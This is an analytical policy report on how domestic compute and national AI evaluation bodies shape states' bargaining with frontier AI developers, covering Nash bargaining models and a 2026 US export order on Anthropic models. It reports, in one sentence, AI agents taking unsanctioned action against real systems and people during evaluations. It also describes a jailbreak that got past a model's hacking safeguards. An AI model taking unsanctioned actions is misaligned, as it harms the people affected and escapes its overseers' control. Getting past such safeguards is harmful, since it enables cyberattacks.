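# How Regional Compute Providers and National AI Evaluation Bodies Affect States' Bargaining Power

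## States, developers and the two kinds of institution

Governments use regional compute providers and national AI evaluation bodies to seek some control over artificial intelligence that foreign companies build. A regional compute provider is a company or public body, other than the dominant American and Chinese cloud firms, that rents or allocates AI computing power in its own country or region. A national evaluation body is a government institute or office that tests the capabilities, risks and safeguards of AI models. Governments pay for or subsidise many of these institutions, and one common defence of the expense is that it strengthens a state's bargaining position with AI companies and with the governments that regulate those companies.

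Only a few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Nearly all of them are subject to the legal authority of their home government, either the United States or China. That authority can affect customers abroad. In June 2026, the US government directed Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its two strongest models, and later lifted the order (Winter-Levy et al., 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*). Home governments also depend on the developers. Segal points out in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, that knowledge of the models' strengths and weaknesses is held mainly inside the companies.

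A state that buys frontier AI therefore has to manage relationships with both the developer and the US government. A ministry with a good contract can still lose access to the model if the US government objects, and the developer may still charge a close American ally the full price.

### What a state buys

Training is the long computation that produces a model from data. Inference is any later use of the finished model to answer a question or do a task. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, likens training to writing a book and inference to printing copies. Training a model costs the same however much people use it, and for the leading models of 2025 it cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Inference costs grow with use. So a country that never trains a large model still needs inference capacity in proportion to how much its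 offices, firms and hospitals use AI.

Training and inference both run on accelerators, chips (usually GPUs) built for the calculations that AI models need. Nvidia supplies over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them to a common unit. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI hardware, uses the H100-equivalent in its dataset *AI Chip Owners*. This is the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a given stock of hardware in peak operations per second. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents.

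Most users of accelerators rent time on them from cloud companies, which buy them in bulk. Even OpenAI and Anthropic rent the vast majority of what they use. Epoch AI lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's.

Training produces a set of numbers, the model's weights, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable hardware. Frontier developers mostly keep the weights of their best models and sell access through an interface, or API. The customer's software sends a request to servers run by the developer or a cloud company, which send back the answer. The supplier can change, limit or stop that service. With an open-weight model, the customer downloads the weights, and nobody can take back the downloaded copy.

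### Where the computing power is

Most published estimates give the United States about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power. The OECD.AI article gives it nearly three-quarters in October 2025, China 15 percent and Europe 5 percent. The American and Chinese shares add up to the figure of about 90 percent that analysts often quote.

The article attributes the three-quarters to US firms. Epoch AI had reported the same American and Chinese shares for May 2025, but for hardware located in each country. These measures differ because American companies own a great deal of hardware abroad. The matching figures suggest that the article may have presented data on where hardware is located as data on who controls it.

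Newer data give a somewhat lower total. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs records and Chinese production data to estimate where AI chips ended up. In October 2026, it put 72 percent of the computing power added since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, leaving 18 percent for all other countries combined. Aditya Vashistha of Cornell University cited this split in a TIME essay, according to Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026). These figures cover only added computing power, but they come close to the shares of everything installed. Stanford HAI estimates that capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and at that pace the hardware that existed at the start of 2022 would make up less than 1 percent of the total by mid-2026.

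| What the count measures | Date | United States | China | Others | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of known AI clusters, by location | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of AI chips added since 2022, by destination | to June 2026 | 72% | about 10% | 18% | Epoch AI, Newsroom America |
| Electricity used by all data centres | 2024 | about 70% with China | (included at left) | 30% | International Energy Agency, via Newsroom America |

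The drop from 90 to 82 percent is not evidence that the rest of the world is catching up, because the methods behind the two figures differ too much. The older shares rest on a list of clusters that researchers could find in public sources. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which describes a dataset of this kind, estimates that it covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance, but still considers the distribution broadly representative. The gaps are worse for China, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because coverage is limited and the country's infrastructure is opaque. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a plausible range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

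Counts also differ depending on whether they measure where chips are located, who owns them, who operates them or who uses them. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48 percent of them by investment value. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that most AI computing power probably goes to users other than the frontier developers.

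A second "90 percent" figure concerns operators. US and Chinese companies run more than 90 percent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, according to research by Vili Lehdonvirta, Zoe Jay Hawkins and Boxi Wu at Oxford, described in a New York Times report that the NZ Herald carried in 2025. The researchers checked the customer websites of nine cloud companies, three American, three Chinese and three European, and found 87 American-run AI hubs, 39 Chinese and six European. The sample left out providers from other countries, such as India and Korea, so the exact percentage is less reliable than the ranking.

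All the counts show that little computing capacity is left for other countries. The Oxford group found large AI facilities in only 32 countries. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) calculate in *The Compute Coalition* that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than a single Amazon site in Indiana that serves Anthropic. They found no major publicly known AI cluster in operation in Australia, Italy or South Korea. The Express Tribune (2026) cites a World Bank estimate that low-income countries host less than 0.1 percent of the world's co-location capacity (data-centre space shared by several customers).

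### Middle powers and smaller states

In AI policy, a middle power is a state with economic or regulatory weight that hosts no frontier developer. A smaller state lacks the market, capital or technical workforce to act alone on most AI issues. Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a middle power is, and neither have writers on AI.

*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, defines middle powers as countries that cannot compete with the United States and China in AI but still aim to influence how others develop, deploy and govern it. It defends "sovereign AI", a loose label it uses for a country's ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with national interests. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) considers a narrower group, chiefly Europe, Japan and South Korea, whose strength lies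 in manufacturing and semiconductors. The Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* uses the term "AI bridge powers" instead.

The sharpest test of whether a jurisdiction is an AI middle power comes from Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. The test is whether any developer headquartered there has trained a frontier model, using the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in California's SB 53. France and Canada are the boundary cases. Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models there, but both companies were below the threshold at the end of July 2026, based on estimates of the computing power they had used. One training run above the threshold by a French developer would take France out of the category. Schwab and colleagues deliberately leave wealth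 out of the definition because including it would exclude Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the sample.

The hosting test is the useful one for bargaining because it separates states that can regulate a model where a company makes it from states that can only regulate its use. But it groups together countries in very different positions. Winter-Levy notes that some are deeply embedded in the supply chains of frontier AI, while others are mainly exposed to its effects. South Korea makes high-bandwidth memory that American technology firms rely on. Kenya has no comparable product, and its market and capital put it closer to the smaller states, whatever laws its parliament drafts. Geography and diplomacy can matter too. Fortune's *'Everyone is hedging.'* (2026) describes "swing countries" such as Kazakhstan, which draws AI investment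 from both the United States and China.

### What the institutions look like

JUPITER, a public supercomputer in Germany, is an example of regional compute. It has 24,000 GPUs, and researchers apply for time on it. If each GPU counts as roughly one H100, JUPITER has about 0.14 percent of the world's total compute as reported by Stanford HAI. That share is large for a public machine but tiny compared with the capacity of the American cloud companies.

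Cassava, a technology company founded by the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa, is a private compute provider. The NZ Herald reported that in 2025 it planned to spend $500 million on five data centres across Africa and had arranged to buy hundreds of Nvidia chips initially. At least 3,000 startups had expressed interest, and the company expected to meet only 10 to 20 percent of the region's demand. Google is among its investors. A provider can thus have its customers and data centres in one region while getting its chips, and some of its capital, from the United States.

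National evaluation bodies are modelled on Britain's AI Safety Institute, which the government founded in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety, and renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. Japan, South Korea, Canada and others followed with their own. These bodies obtain an AI model, set it tasks that would reveal a dangerous ability (such as helping with a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network), try to defeat its safeguards, and report the results to ministers, the developer or the public. Testing can also reveal behaviour that evaluators weren't looking for. In July 2026, as Schwab and colleagues report, the British institute disclosed that AI agents, which are models acting on their own over many steps, had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people nineteen times in ten evaluation runs.

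National AI evaluation bodies are seldom regulators. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, almost none of these bodies has the power to act on its findings, and no jurisdiction outside the European Union legally requires model developers to submit to evaluation. Their influence therefore has to come from the information they hold and their ability to share it with others.

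### What states negotiate over

No single counterpart can grant a state everything it wants. Developers set prices and decide who tests a model early, cloud companies choose where to build, and home governments can attach conditions to chips and models alike. The main terms are these:

- Continuity of access, meaning how far a state can count on keeping a model that its hospitals or agencies already use, and how much notice it gets before a withdrawal. A developer can promise this only as far as its home government allows.
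- Price, together with quality of service. Qhala, a Kenyan startup in the NZ Herald's report, rents computing power outside Africa, and its staff crowd their work into the morning, while most American programmers are asleep, to get faster transfers. Near-frontier Chinese open-weight models, which Brookings describes as available at very low marginal cost, give buyers a cheaper product to point to.
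- Early access for testing, so that a national evaluation body can examine a model before its release.
- Data location: where the servers stand, who runs them and whose law applies. Suppliers have made a product line of this. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* surveys packages from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud division and OpenAI that offer more domestic control over computing, data and the local running of models.
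- Security conditions, which usually run from the home government to the buyer. To obtain AI technology from Nvidia and Microsoft, a company in the United Arab Emirates agreed with the Biden administration to exclude Chinese equipment, according to the report in the NZ Herald. The demand may widen. Brookings discusses a draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August 2026, telling recipients that membership of Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain group, is incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it.
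- Investment and local jobs. Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan prompted commitments of more than £14 billion, by Chatham House's account. States also compete with one another for such projects, and inside the European Union, Brookings observes, governments still contend over which country will host the computing power and capture the jobs and commercial returns.

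## How fallback options and mutual need set bargaining power

When a state and its supplier negotiate over price, continuity of access, early testing and other terms, they are dividing something of value. Bargaining power is the share of a deal's gains that a party can secure. It depends on what each party would have without a deal, which can matter more than wealth. A rich state with no substitute for a model may get poor terms from a company that would lose little by not selling to it.

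### How two parties divide a deal

The usual formula comes from *The Bargaining Problem* by the mathematician John Nash (1950). Nash imagined two parties who can gain by cooperating in several ways and have to settle on one. Trade between two nations was among his examples. He assumed that both parties are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about what the other wants. He listed conditions that a sensible agreement should meet. No other available agreement should be one that both parties would prefer. If the situation is symmetric, the parties should do equally well. Removing options that they would have turned down anyway should not change the agreement. Nash proved that the only agreement that meets these conditions is the one that maximises the product of the two parties' gains, measured against what each would get without an agreement.

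Let *V* be the total value of an agreement, *d*<sub>s</sub> the state's fallback and *d*<sub>f</sub> the frontier developer's fallback. If the state ends up with *x*, it gains *x* − *d*<sub>s</sub> and the developer gains *V* − *x* − *d*<sub>f</sub>. Two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so

*x* = *d*<sub>s</sub> + (*V* − *d*<sub>s</sub> − *d*<sub>f</sub>)/2

Each party gets what its fallback would have given it, plus half of the surplus from the agreement. The equal split depends on the parties being able to compensate each other in money, or in something else that both value at a constant rate. A state that offers land or permits instead may get a different split.

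Suppose that access to a frontier model is worth 100 to the state and the developer together, in millions of dollars a year. Without a deal, the state would use weaker software worth 20, and the developer would earn 10 by using the same staff and servers for someone else. The surplus from a deal is therefore 70, and an even split gives the state 20 + 35 = 55. Now suppose the state builds computing capacity at home and runs an open-weight model on it, which raises its fallback to 60. The surplus shrinks to 30, and the state gets 60 + 15 = 75. Improving its fallback by 40 has raised what it gets from the deal by 20.

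Those 20 points come out of the developer's share, which drops from 45 to 25. The frontier model is no more useful than before, so the state has in effect paid for a data centre to get a discount on the model.

The data centre helps the state more if the deal might be revoked. Let *q* be the probability of revocation, which would take away a model the state already uses and leave it with only its fallback. With the old fallback, the state can expect 55(1 − *q*) + 20*q*, or 55 − 35*q*. With the new one, it can expect 75(1 − *q*) + 60*q*, or 75 − 15*q*. The difference is 20 + 20*q*, which is 22 if the risk is one in ten. If revocation is certain, the difference is 40, because the state then relies entirely on its fallback.

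This gain has to cover the cost of building, measured in the same units over the same period. At a cost of 15, the capacity pays for itself even with no risk of revocation. At 25, it does so only if *q* is above a quarter. Above 40, it never does unless it also earns other income, such as rent from local firms. A minister who defends an expensive data centre by citing the risk of a cut-off is implicitly claiming that *q* is high enough to justify the cost.

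The calculation optimistically treats the fallback as equally good before a deal and after a revocation. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that when two Anthropic models went offline in June 2026, businesses that had built them into their work stopped mid-task. A state that needs six months to move its hospitals to another model has a much worse fallback during those months than it had before it signed. The difference is smaller if the substitute was already running.

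### Threats to walk away

Economists have often used a party's best alternative elsewhere as its fallback in Nash's bargaining formula. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) compared this practice with a step-by-step analysis of how strategic bargainers would behave, which predicts that an alternative affects the deal only if the party would really take it. In the experiment, this prediction did well against the conventional one.

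If neither side in the example gets anything while they argue, they split the 100 equally. The state then gains nothing by threatening to leave for a fallback of 20, because the developer knows that leaving would make the state worse off. A fallback of 45 wouldn't change the split either. A fallback of 60 would, but the developer only has to match it, so the state gets 60 instead of 75.

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, help to show when Nash's formula applies. They modelled parties who take turns making offers and want to settle either because waiting leaves them worse off or because the talks might collapse. As either motive becomes very weak, the outcome approaches Nash's result. The fallback to use in the formula is what each party has during the talks if the motive is to avoid delay, or what each would have after the talks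 failed if the motive is to avoid collapse.

| How the state can use its fallback | State's result with a fallback of 20 | With a fallback of 60 | Gain, with revocation risk *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the talks | 55 | 75 | 20 + 20*q* |
| Only by walking away | 50 | 60 | 10 + 30*q* |

Computing capacity that already serves ministries during a dispute improves a state's terms more than capacity it could turn to only by breaking off talks. The second kind is mainly insurance. It can still be worth having, but it may not bring down prices.

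### When one side needs the deal more

Assuming equal bargaining skill overstates most states' position, because a few developers sell to many buyers and computing capacity is scarce. Leicht's *Import Imperatives*, an essay on how middle powers should buy frontier AI, points out that exporters can easily move this capacity to uses they consider more important, such as large training runs or customers at home. Having these alternatives raises the developer's fallback. If the developer could earn 40 elsewhere instead of 10, the state's payoff would fall from 55 to 40.

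A weak bargainer may get less than half of the surplus. If the state gets only 30 percent, it ends up with 41 points under the old fallback and 69 under the better one, a gain of 28 points rather than the 20 it would get from an even split. A state facing a take-it-or-leave-it offer gets no more than its fallback, so it would gain the full 40 points. Better fallbacks therefore help the weakest bargainers most, and these are often the states least able to pay for them.

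Conditions other than Nash's are also reasonable. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, started from a different set of four conditions and reached a different unique solution, in which each party's gain is proportional to the most it could have hoped for. In the example, both parties could hope for at most 70, so the two solutions agree. They can differ when the parties cannot pay each other freely in money.

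The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account of unequal need in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which drew on Nazi Germany's trade with smaller countries in south-eastern Europe. Any government can stop its trade with another country, but how much influence this gives it depends on how much the other country gains from the trade and how hard it would be for that country to find other suppliers or buyers. Shipments that make up a large part of a small country's trade can be a tiny part of a large country's.

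The example doesn't show this asymmetry, because both sides would lose 35 if the talks failed. Losing 35 might force a small state's health service to close clinics, while a large developer might barely notice the loss. Nash measured gains by how much the parties value them, and on that measure the party more afraid of failure accepts less than half of the money.

Hirschman's theory predicts that a state will get better terms if it can buy from several suppliers or sells something the other side cannot easily replace, as South Korea does with its memory chips. He also described a "supply effect", in which countries use trade to build up stocks and favour reliable partners. An essay on interest.co.nz finds the same behaviour today in stockpiles of rare earths and efforts at self-sufficiency in semiconductors. But Leicht notes that nobody can stockpile AI capability, since somebody has to supply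 computing power for every answer. Accelerators and downloaded model weights are the closest thing to a stockpile.

### Chokepoints

Buying from several suppliers helps much less if one government has authority over all of them. Farrell and Newman (2019) built a theory of "weaponised interdependence" on this point. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the term as a condition in which an actor can use its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

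In Farrell and Newman's account, companies built the networks of global finance and communication for commercial reasons. New users join where most others already are, and big operators have lower costs, so most traffic comes to pass through a few hubs. One hub is SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments. It grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, it also needs suitable laws and agencies. In 2019 they judged that the United States could collect enormous amounts of data from the internet but lacked the institutions to make its internet companies shut other countries out.

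Frontier AI does not fit the theory perfectly because, as Woodward and Rogoyski observe, its hub is a handful of products and the cloud infrastructure behind them rather than a network. Customers can leave more easily because they are less tied to one another. A bank cannot usefully leave SWIFT by itself while the banks it deals with still use it, but a ministry can change models without waiting for any other ministry. The high cost of training still keeps the number of suppliers small.

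Farrell and Newman also accept that some markets have no single point of control, such as oil, which comes from many sources. Good open-weight models would make AI more like oil. How much more depends on the frontier premium, the gap in usefulness between the best models and the cheap alternatives. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that, for now, countries outside the United States must choose between models they could lose at any moment and domestic or open models that are a step behind.

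The theory also predicts that the more a government exploits its hubs, the more other countries try to do without them. Farrell and Newman expected America's West European allies to matter most because they are the most able to set up alternatives. Woodward and Rogoyski find a precedent in satellite navigation. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems (Galileo, GLONASS and BeiDou). The European case shows that even decades of alliance with Washington did not make its assurances fully credible.

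A fallback is harder to sustain in AI than in navigation, though. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading-edge models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. A working navigation system stays useful for a long time, while a state that builds an AI fallback has to keep spending just to avoid falling further behind. The theory may be right that countries will look for alternatives, but it gives little indication of how good those alternatives will be.

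### The home government as a third party

Nash's formula has two parties, but a deal on frontier AI has at least three, because the developer's home government can block a sale that both the buyer and the developer want. The US did this on 12 June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to get a licence before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski stress that existing plans for supplier failure did not cover such a case. Anthropic had not failed as a supplier, and it had no power to fix the problem. The order lasted 18 days, according to Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026).

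A two-party bargaining model could not have predicted this, because the AI models were as useful on 12 June as the day before and neither side's fallback option had changed.

If the state, the developer and the government must all agree, and the government will accept something in return for its consent, Nash's method divides the surplus into thirds. With the government's fallback set at zero, the state gets about 43 if its own fallback is 20, and 70 if its fallback is 60. But if the government counts the deal as a security loss of 80, the 70 points of surplus cannot compensate it, and no deal is possible.

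Blocking a sale also hurts the home government. Kerry (2026) points out in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* that the June order conflicts with the administration's own aim of exporting American AI. Leicht describes a complete cut-off as a "nuclear option" that would wreck the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business for a long time. The prospect of such harm did not deter Washington in June, though it may have helped keep the order short. A state that wants to influence the home government has to make blocking a sale more damaging to that government or offer something it wants, and the developer's need for customers provides only part of this leverage.

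A government can also limit what foreign buyers get without blocking a sale. The think tank CEPA reports that an executive order in June 2026 created a voluntary 30-day period for developers to share their most advanced models with US agencies before release. Chicago Policy Review describes a trend towards "capability tiering", in which different countries would receive different versions of the same American systems. Under tiering, a state could keep its supplier and contract but still get a weaker model than American customers do.

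A state can therefore have a much stronger bargaining position with a developer than with that developer's home government. If a state has contracts with three American developers and one raises its prices, the state can move to the other two. If that makes its fallback worth 80, it gets 85 under the formula. If Washington restricts all three developers, the state's fallback returns to 20.

Developers can be useful allies because they lose sales when their government intervenes. A better fallback weakens the alliance somewhat, because the developer gains less from the deal (15 instead of 35 in the example) and so has less reason to argue the state's case in Washington. A buyer also can't always tell who made a decision. Leicht warns that exporters can always pretend to face constraints outside the contract.

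### Where compute and evaluation come in

Nobody can measure *V*, *d*<sub>s</sub> or *d*<sub>f</sub> precisely. The value of a frontier model to a tax office depends on tasks the office has not yet tried it on, and changes whenever a better open-weight model appears. Nash also assumed that each party knows the other's preferences. In practice, the developer can see how heavily a customer uses its service, while the customer knows little about the developer's costs or other offers. The numbers in the example are therefore useful mainly for showing the direction of an effect.

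Some models of sovereign AI leave out the supplier's side of the bargain. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) describes a planner who chooses how open to be to the rest of the world and divides a budget between data, computing power, models and local norms until an extra dollar would do equally well in each. No supplier changes its price in response, so the model doesn't account for the 20-point discount. Unlike the simple bargaining formula, however, it includes a term for control over models that multiplies data by computing power. The term is zero if either is missing, so accelerators add little to a state's fallback if the state has no usable data.

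A compute provider or an evaluation body could change the formula's result in several ways, each starting from the base case in which the state gets 55.

| What changes | From | To | State's result | What might cause it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State's fallback | 20 | 60 | 75 | Domestic compute running an adequate substitute |
| Developer's fallback | 10 | 0 | 60 | Joint buying, or a credible threat to close a market |
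| Value of the deal | 100 | 120 | 65 | Sites and power for the developer, or tests that make a model safe to use more widely |
| Risk of revocation | 20% | 0 | 55 instead of 48 | A dependable commitment from the home government |

Compute can increase a state's bargaining power by improving its fallback, or by making a deal more valuable to a developer that needs somewhere to build. These uses can conflict, because accelerators that a state reserves for its own emergency use are not available to attract a developer. Hosting can also lead to an "obsolescing bargain", in which the host gains leverage once the investor has sunk its money into buildings.

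An evaluation body cannot offer a substitute model. It could raise the value of a deal by finding faults that the developer then fixes, or by showing a hospital which tasks it can safely hand over to the model. If the state can legally keep an unsafe model off its market, good evidence makes a ban more believable, which gives the developer more to lose. Most evaluation bodies are not backed by that legal power.

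Testing can also correct a state's view of its own position. Suppose officials believe their fallback is worth 20, and tests show that an open-weight model they can already run does the same work well enough to be worth 60. Their fallback is then worth 40 more than they thought, and they didn't have to build anything. They still have to convince the developer to get a better price, so a published result from reputable testers would help more in the talks than a private one. A test could also show that the state has no adequate substitute. Officials would have reason to learn this before negotiating, but they might also have reason not to publish it.

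Leicht matches different remedies to three dangers: overcharging, throttled supply and a complete cut-off. Leicht argues that minor worries about price do not justify an expensive independent system, since being able to switch between suppliers is enough. Using inference providers in different places helps against throttling. Against a cut-off, Leicht suggests some secure domestic infrastructure for national security work, and a developer somewhat behind the frontier, such as Mistral, as a joint fallback for European allies.

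Domestic compute makes a revocation less damaging but not obviously less likely, because *q* depends mostly on the home government. An evaluation body might reduce *q* if that government valued its findings enough to want to maintain good relations. It might also increase *q*, since a test that exposes a dangerous capability could give the home government a reason to restrict the model.

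## How a developer's home government can cut off access

The US government can restrict the chips that run AI, the weights of a trained model, or the use of a model on the developer's servers. A ban on using a hosted model can end access at once, but a country cut off from new chips or weights keeps the chips and downloaded weights it already has. Before June 2026, the US government had applied export controls only to chips, the equipment for making them and, formally but not in practice, weights.

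### From chips to model weights

Export controls require a company to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on civilian products with military uses. From October 2022, BIS issued a series of rules restricting exports of advanced AI chips, and some of the machinery for making them, to destinations and buyers it considered a security risk (King & Spalding, *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*, 2025).

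On 13 January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office, BIS released the AI Diffusion rule, which extended chip licensing to the whole world. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies were exempt from most licensing, while most other countries faced national quotas on total computing power, according to Orrick's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items and AI Model Weights* (2025). The bottom tier, which included China and Russia, remained almost entirely shut out. BIS also introduced controls on the unpublished weights of the most advanced closed models, as Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes. These controls covered models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

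In May 2025 the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, saying that it "would have stifled American innovation" (quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, 2026). A year later, the law firm Mayer Brown still described the rule as subject to a policy of non-enforcement. The change freed most countries from the quotas, but it also left the 18 allies without a working, published rule that set them apart from everyone else.

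### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that got past Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

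Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

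The order also applied inside the United States, because American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as a "deemed export". It covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that a business could violate such an order without anyone logging in to the model, if a tool used by its foreign staff sends requests to the model automatically. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for every customer. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

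After two weeks of intensive talks, Lutnick lifted part of the order on 26 June, exempting the organisations named in an annex from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The annex listed more than 100 organisations, all US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Their foreign employees could use the model, and so could Anthropic's, but no foreign government or company was on the list. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

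| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | The general public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12–26 June | No customer | No customer |
| 26–30 June | No customer | More than 100 approved US institutions |
| From 1 July | The general public | Approved US institutions, with wider access still under discussion on 30 June |

The last entry matters to foreign governments because, although the licence requirement had ended, Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the US government on access for other Glasswing partners, including international ones.

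The withdrawal came with conditions. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for future ones and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose licences if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic also promised US agencies expanded early access to models and their safeguards, technical staff to work alongside government testers, and a "significant compute allocation" for government research. Some of this extended nearly two years of existing cooperation. Still, other governments have to bargain for such commitments, and Washington obtained them from a company whose best products it had just forced off the market.

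### The security case and Anthropic's reply

The government never published the order or its evidence. The public record consists mostly of Anthropic's statements, a few remarks by officials, and reports by journalists who saw copies of Lutnick's letters. On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations he had relied on and his criteria for restoring access. They also asked whether the department had tested all models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). When Lutnick exempted the first organisations eight days later, Axios reported that it was unclear how the original concerns had been resolved.

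Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other "countries of concern" could use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Bloomberg's reporters, who saw the same letter, wrote that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Both accounts can be true if he named the kind of risk that the regulations require but gave no evidence for it.

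The sides also disagree about what happened before the letter. SOFX's *Fable 5 Jailbreak Dispute Triggers First U.S. Export Ban* (2026) reports that David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said the government had warned Anthropic's chief executive about a jailbreak found by a trusted partner. The administration held that the company had not responded seriously. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

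Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In later tests, the company found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same. If these results are right, the order did little to keep the abilities in Amazon's report from foreign intelligence services, which could get them from other models. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

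More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic. But the company had a large commercial stake in the outcome, and its tests addressed only the report that set off the dispute. They do not rule out a broader jailbreak that would give users of Fable 5 the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5, and Anthropic expects that someone will probably find one eventually. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) questions the legal reasoning but accepts that the models' reported offensive capabilities gave the security concern a factual basis.

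Some observers suspected a political motive for the order. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company sought to keep the Pentagon from using them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. It is unclear how much the dispute over Pentagon use mattered. If it did matter, foreign customers lost a model partly because of a quarrel they had no part in and could not have prevented.

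### Using a model as an "export"

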